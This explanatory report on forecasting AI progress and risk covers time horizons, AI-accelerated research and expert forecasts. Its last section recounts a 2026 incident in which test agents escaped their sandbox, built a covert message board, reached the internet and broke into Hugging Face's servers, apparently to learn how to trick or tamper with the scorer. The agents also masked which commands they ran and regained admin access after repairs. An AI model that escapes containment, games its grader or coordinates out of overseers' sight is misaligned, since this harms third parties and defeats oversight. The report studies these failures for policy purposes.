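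The 33-fold figure is less reliable than OpenAI's success rates, because it compares internal data with Naam's reconstruction rather than with METR's own measurements. METR's 80% horizons are also weak, because its curve has too few parameters to fit them separately from the 50% horizons, as METR (2026) acknowledges. An 80% success rate is a strict standard for real work, since even a perfect model would miss it if more than a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over were impossible. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has published less detailed data and may be further ahead.

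Despite these weaknesses, the internal data are a good reason not to treat "27 hours" as a measure of what AI can do in an office. Someone forecasting when AI will automate research should give these data more weight than METR's chart, because the data measure research itself.

### What a longer horizon warns of

A time horizon measures capability, and capability alone does not cause harm. It is an early warning signal only for dangers that become more likely when a model can work for longer without help, such as long cyberattacks or AI research that people no longer closely supervise. The working month is a convenient target, since nobody has shown that anything changes abruptly at 167 hours. The signal's detection and false alarm rates also cannot be calculated, because there is no set of past disasters and harmless cases to test it on.

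Nguyen and Fithian mention a comparison between METR's chart and the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped alert the world to global warming. Both track the growth of something that might cause harm, rather than the harm itself. But METR's time horizons are statistical estimates that depend on a particular set of tasks, unlike carbon dioxide, a physical quantity that any laboratory can measure.

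The success rate to watch depends on the danger. The hypothetical model with a 64-minute horizon completes 13-hour tasks about a tenth of the time. An employer would find that useless, but an attacker may need only one success, and ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one. Retrying helps less than this in practice because real attempts are far from independent. GPT-5, for example, consistently fails a third of the tasks near its horizon. Even so, a chart of 50% horizons can make models look further from some dangers than they are.

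Some warning signals weaken as AI capabilities grow. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. Fewer alarms from a company's monitors are therefore weak evidence that its models have become safer.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolation becomes less reliable if AI changes the speed of its own development. Companies already use AI heavily for research. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and by October OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures measure effort, and OpenAI said in an earlier report, *Research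 acceleration*, that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. The published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

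Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Published summaries also differ on the period of comparison. Mowshowitz gives March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), gives the twelve months before October 2025. To verify this estimate, a government would need access to a company's private records.

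Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Progress comes from two sources, larger training runs and better methods. Suppose each contributes 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. If training runs keep growing at the old pace, doubling the total to 4 requires 3 units from better methods. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

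output = √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, tripling output requires nine times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which rises to about 10 after accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

However, the calculation greatly magnifies the uncertainty. If AI caused all the acceleration, METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times becomes about 2.6 to 25 times for labour. Another approach gives a lower bound. The code that Anthropic's staff contributed each day rose eightfold, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

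Faster progress today doesn't prove that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In Davidson's view, the Anthropic findings are strong evidence for the first step. They are also evidence against some economists' view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, though the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson is unsure whether progress will keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

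Lead time depends greatly on whether growth is steady or accelerating. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach a working month after about 8 months and a working year after 13, compared with 9 and 22 months if every doubling took 3.6 months. If the acceleration continued, the horizon would grow without limit within 18 months, so something would have to interrupt it. But the two curves are almost the same for the first few months and the measurements are noisy, so forecasters might be unable to tell them apart until much of the lead time had passed.

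Governments that watch only public models have even less time, because companies use new models internally before they release them. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's latest internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR also does not promise to test every public model, and each evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

An international agreement can take years to negotiate. Governments took 30 months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. Over that period, an AI time horizon that doubles every 7 months would grow about 20-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months would grow about 320-fold.

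## Expert forecasts of AI progress and AI risk

Researchers can use trends to estimate when AI models will complete month-long tasks, but not how likely the models are to cause a catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe has happened that could supply a base rate. Instead, they ask people for their judgement and turn it into probabilities. They have done this for long enough to check some of the answers, and most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

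### From judgement to a number

Elicitation means getting people to state what they believe as a probability. It works best with questions that someone can settle later, such as whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A question like "Will AI be dangerous?" is too vague to score.

Organisers of forecasting tournaments score participants' forecasts, often with the Brier score. Researchers called the top 2% of participants "superforecasters", as Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann explain. Identifying them takes several years, hundreds of questions and thousands of participants, according to Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024). Superforecasters earned the title mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon, so their record doesn't show how well they can judge the risk of extinction by 2100.

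Organisers then have to combine the answers, and their method can change what a government should do. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The median is 1% and the average is 5.3%. The average depends mostly on the most worried expert, whereas the median would still be 1% if that expert had answered 90%. A precaution that costs 2% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the government uses the average, but not if it uses the median. A government that thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the average, but most published figures on AI risk are medians.

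### A tournament about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, according to FRI's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

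The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed this eightfold gap. Each side had some reason to distrust the other, because people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, and superforecasters had built their reputation on very different questions.

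By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about AI's performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
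| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached olympiad gold in July 2025. The superforecasters' answer to that question earns a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. However, the four results in the table provide less evidence than they seem to, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models and are closer to one large surprise than to four.

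The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The group's median was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

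The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term warnings to trust. So far it hasn't, because the correlation between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every danger tested.

### The continuing panel

A single tournament records opinion at one moment, but in 2025 FRI began surveying a fixed group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel (LEAP), which started with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies. FRI puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

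Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of how long a task AI models would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

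Superforecasters on the panel are no longer more sceptical than experts about AI progress. They expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. Both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, but the superforecasters' average rose twice as much. The surveys and participants differ from those of 2022, so the comparison is rough, but events seem to have changed the superforecasters' views more than debate did.

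In May and June 2026, the panel turned to forecasting disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Slow" progress means AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI has since asked four leading AI models a similar question, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares their answers with the panel's.

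| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

AI models now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems in a forecasting tournament. But skill at ordinary questions doesn't validate the estimates in the last row of the table, just as it didn't validate the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. The four models' estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

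The panel considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. Questions worded precisely enough to score can exclude events that policymakers would care about just as much.

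### One forecaster's review of the record

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared these forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Almost everyone had forecast slower progress than occurred, according to Todd, whose own forecasts were also too slow. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

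Forecasters did even worse on mathematical research. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters put the chance for that year at 5%. That September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

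Todd attributes the underestimates to two mistakes. The first was assuming that AI would progress at a rate about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. The second was expecting test scores to rise by a fixed number of points. If capability grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled is a sign of much larger gains to come.

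The timing of such a review somewhat exaggerates the bias. AI progress can exceed an end-of-2026 forecast as early as July, but a forecast that was too high isn't proven wrong until the deadline passes. Todd's own forecast that AI companies' revenue will reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. Forecasters were also right that AI would have little visible effect on employment and economic output by now. A government could fairly conclude that experts have underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities improve, but it has no similar evidence that they underestimate how quickly AI changes the economy.

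Forecasters who notice the bias can also overcorrect. After one surprisingly strong result in early 2026, Cotra guessed in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the time horizon at 50% success would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it. METR's figure in November was 27 hours.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

A scenario is a different kind of forecast, which tells one story in detail, with dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes AI companies automating their own research and building superhuman AI during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the companies slow down and one in which they race. Daniel Kokotajlo previously worked at OpenAI.

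Details make a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of happening exactly as told. A scenario's date can also be earlier than its writers' median forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but they thought it more likely than not to arrive later.

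They have published their revisions, which makes them unusually easy to hold to account.

| Date | Published revision |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace (later data suggested 75%) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Timelines slightly shorter; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 |
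| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The first row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). At 65% of the scenario's pace, its final stretch would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The automated coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The superhuman AI researcher milestone comes later, when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI.

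The April change came partly from new data and partly from a change of mind. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. With his estimated doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August the team was unhappy with this method because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers instead.

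The November revision rests mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's central estimate was 1.9 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times its earlier rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, admit that even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance.

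Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate from the speed-up when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their model that matched the speed-up, and in half of those the superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. This earliest date deserves the least weight, because their model had assigned a very low probability to what happened. Something in the model is therefore probably wrong, and selecting the runs that matched doesn't fix it. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

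The speed-up estimate is also uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. With a speed-up of 1.1 times and the same 80% share, AI would have raised the pace by only 8%. The public version of METR's report also omits the evidence that larger training runs can't explain the change.

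Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, while the median expert on the panel gave roughly a 20% chance of something similar by 2039. The panel used a definition that is stricter about cost and answered six months before METR's report, but those differences can hardly explain the whole gap.

Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, so revisions alone do not discredit them. Revisions that always go the same way are more suspicious, because a forecaster who can guess the direction of the next revision should make it now. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033 in successive years, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed*. The AI 2027 team has moved its dates both later and earlier, which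 is a point in its favour.

### Should governments use numbers nobody can score?

Forecasts of AI capabilities can prove wrong within a year or two, and governments can learn from the errors. They get almost no such feedback from forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 5%. If no catastrophe occurs by then, the first will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second 95%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.05 to 1. If a catastrophe does occur, the evidence will arrive too late to help governments prevent it.

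One argument for using the numbers anyway is that governments make a judgement about probability even when they refuse them. A government that rejects a precaution as too expensive has assumed, under the cost-loss rule, that the probability is below some level. Stating that level lets other people challenge it. Some evidence also suggests that collective forecasts in general deserve attention. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which forecasts broadly matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

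Another argument is that some decisions should be the same whichever estimate is right. In a later FRI study, a group worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a sceptical group gave 0.12%. A precaution that would remove a tenth of the risk is worth taking if it costs less than a tenth of the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss. If it costs a hundred-thousandth of the loss, the probability must exceed 0.01%, so both groups should support it. If it costs a thousandth, the probability must exceed 1%, so only the worried group should.

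The two estimates in this example differ by a factor of more than 160, and no track record shows which is more accurate. Governments therefore can't use them to decide on expensive measures, where they most need guidance, and companies and campaigners can each quote the figure that suits them. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, so a median given to two decimal places looks more precise than it is. Slowing AI also has downsides that a probability of disaster leaves out. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the panel's forecasts for rapid progress include a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

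Monitoring, testing and emergency planning are cheap enough to be justified even on the sceptics' figures, and none of them requires an exact date. To justify a long pause in AI development, a government would need evidence that narrows the range of forecasts.

### Forecasts tied to an observation

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event, assuming another happens. If a government can observe the second event early, it can decide beforehand how to respond.

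For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

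The two numbers imply something about how likely the experts thought this was. For any one person's beliefs to be consistent,

P(epidemic) = P(epidemic if AI passes) × P(AI passes) + P(epidemic if not) × P(AI does not pass)

The experts put the overall risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI passed the test, which implies at most a 20% chance of passing. The question assumed a test in early 2026, but most participants expected AI to need until after 2030 to pass. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. By the experts' figures, the risk was then five times as great, and a ministry planning to have safeguards ready by 2030 would have been about five years late.

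Experts in the study also estimated the effect of safeguards, under a different assumption. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models proprietary and protected them against users who trick models into ignoring their rules, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but nobody has tested the effect.

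A drop of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, because each epidemic in the study kills at least 100,000 people. The true benefit could be much larger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, the same 0.85-point change. It equates this increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The severity of the epidemic matters more here than the disagreements about its probability.

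Experts may not stand by a conditional forecast once the condition is met. After o3's result, someone whose forecast was 1.5% could decide that the test was a poorer guide to danger than it had seemed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is an honest correction or a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Asking experts in advance what other evidence they would need makes this kind of avoidance harder.

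A condition can also be a sign of danger without being its cause. In Alexander's election example, a forecast that the economy will do badly if one party wins doesn't show what voting for that party would do, because a bad economy might be what helps it win. Similarly, passing a virology test may show that a model is generally capable. Training it to fail the test would remove the warning but might not reduce the danger. The expert panel's fivefold gap between rapid and slow progress has the same weakness, because a world where AI advances slowly could differ in other ways that make it safer. FRI is studying whether AI forecasters can separate cause from correlation by testing them on a strategy game that researchers can replay with a single change.

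The best observations to watch for are both reasonably likely and strongly linked to the danger. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, an observation that has a 10% chance of occurring and would raise the estimate to 5% will change it by 0.8 percentage points on average, counting the small fall if it does not occur. An observation that has a 0.1% chance of occurring and would raise the estimate to 50% will change it by only 0.1 points on average.

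The Forecasting Research Institute describes how the worried and sceptical groups, 22 people in all, searched together for questions of this kind that would resolve by 2030. General measures of capability may be too imprecise for this purpose. The four AI models' estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of only 1.42 on the assumption that the best score on a broad index of AI tests would reach the top quarter of their expectations by March 2027. The virology result had raised the experts' estimate of a much more specific danger fivefold, and it also indicated which companies and laboratories could reduce that danger.

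## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a warning, and the UN panel that assessed it

Forecasters have to rely mostly on judgement to estimate how likely AI is to escape human control, but in July 2026 governments got a real incident to examine. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a scientific panel that the United Nations had created a year earlier published an assessment of what the intrusion meant.

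### How a test turned into an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. It had also turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its public models, to measure what the models could do without them.

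The agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to leave messages for one another on this server and then to reach the internet through it. They searched outside services for help with the test, found Hugging Face login credentials that were publicly visible online, and used flaws in the company's systems to get further in. According to OpenAI's technical report, by 13 July they had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

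Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on its own network, and a day later it connected the attack to its test. The disclosed damage was small. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or software, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that apparently related to hacking tests.

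### What METR found about scale and motive

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives their main findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

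Within four hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they already had the answers. But some had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they expected an automatic scorer to reject any flag obtained by cheating. The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

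The choice of tasks made this behaviour more likely. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up.

Most of the deception the investigators found was aimed at the automatic scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of those examined, agents made it look as if they had run one command while running another. Some also recruited others to end their runs early, at the risk of failing, to test how the scorer reacted. The investigators rarely found agents trying to mislead people. One of the worst such cases was a proposed change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description.

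OpenAI chose which dates and questions the investigators could examine, and the investigators could not run the experimental model. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, commenters objected that the investigators had used GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR took no payment and, in a statement that beSpacific (2026) reproduces, said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but weaker evidence of why they came to behave this way.

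### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report also describes what had happened on the same server in the two months before the attack.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the server and failed | No reported response |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages on the server and reached the internet; an internal team noticed both | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not realise how significant this was |
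| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet | The alert that exposed them came on 19 July |

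OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers, which left ample time to stop a test. As at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, some people had seen the problem, but the information did not reach those who could have prevented it from happening again.

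The important alert is easy to pick out afterwards. To judge it fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts were false alarms. But the cost-loss rule suggests that the on-call staff should have stopped the run even if most were, because pausing one test does little harm.

### Which parts of a worse accident were present

In the nuclear engineers' terms, the intrusion is a precursor and loss of control is the serious accident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

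| Part of the chain | In July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue something their developers did not ask for | Present: they tried to trick the scorer |
| Agents can get past security controls | Present, at two companies |
| Agents coordinate without permission | Present |
| The developer does not notice | Present for 11 days, from 8 to 19 July |
| Agents try to deceive people | Rare |
| Agents pursue aims that outlast the test | Partly present: some stopped working on their own tasks to gain access for the group |
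| People cannot stop the agents | Absent: OpenAI ended the runs and had shut down the experimental model by 25 July |
| Severe harm | Absent |

The agents' recovery in early July is the most worrying part of this record. OpenAI rebuilt the server, but within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI was able to stop the agents only after it understood what it had to stop.

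One incident cannot show how often such intrusions happen. If they occurred at random and at a constant rate, one in a year would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a rate anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year. The rate is unlikely to be constant, because companies keep changing their models and safeguards. The 700 agents do not count as 700 separate incidents, because they mostly shared a model and a message board.

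A precursor estimate also needs the chance that the incident would have become a disaster. Nuclear engineers can calculate that chance partly from tests of pumps and generators, but nobody has a comparable record of how often agents resist shutdown.

Counting more incidents will help only if companies look for them in the same way. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, notes that Anthropic found three similar break-ins by its own models, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its data. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the count rises next year, it may be because more people are searching.

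### Two scientific bodies that advise governments

Governments have two main international sources of scientific advice on such evidence. The newer is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and its first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel writes a yearly report on non-military AI and shorter thematic briefs on urgent subjects. Its mandate is to record where scientists agree and disagree without prescribing policy, as the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* explains.

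The older source is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Bengio chaired the interim version, which the UK government published six months later.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of advanced general-purpose AI |
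| Authors | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | About 100 experts, led by Bengio |
| Sponsor | United Nations | UK government, with the backing of about 30 countries and international organisations |
| United States | Voted against the appointments in February 2026 | Backed the 2025 report but not the 2026 one |
| China | Voted for the appointments | Backed both reports |

Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members, while 117 countries voted for them. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has therefore distanced itself from both bodies. American officials can still read the reports, but this distance makes either body a weaker basis for an agreement that the United States would have to join.

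Both bodies describe disagreement about catastrophic risk without resolving it. On losing control of AI, the 2025 Safety Report said that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", while others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Neither body gives a probability, so a government applying the cost-loss rule has to get one elsewhere. Bengio's role in both also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups.

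The panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but the AI panel's findings need no approval from the UN. This helped the AI panel publish its assessment of the intrusion just two months after OpenAI's disclosure. It also means that governments have not committed themselves to its findings.

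The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists the panel's findings, including that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions and that reliable ways of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Both findings looked prescient within weeks, but neither was specific enough to score as a forecast.

The report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. On the same days, OpenAI was finishing repairs to the server its agents had taken over and restarting the test. Delegates were discussing whether agents could escape control while the best evidence was still known only within OpenAI. The panel's next yearly report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

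### What the panel inferred, and what it declined to predict

The panel released its first thematic brief, on the intrusion, on 21 September. Bengio summarised the argument by naming three conditions that researchers had long said could lead to a loss of control:

1. a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended
2. the capability to pursue it
3. an environment that allows it

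All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. In OpenAI's case, the misaligned goal was to trick the scorer, the capability was finding and combining unknown security flaws, and the environment was a shared server with inadequate monitoring.

The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel saw a more serious problem in the possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. If so, safeguards designed today might fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

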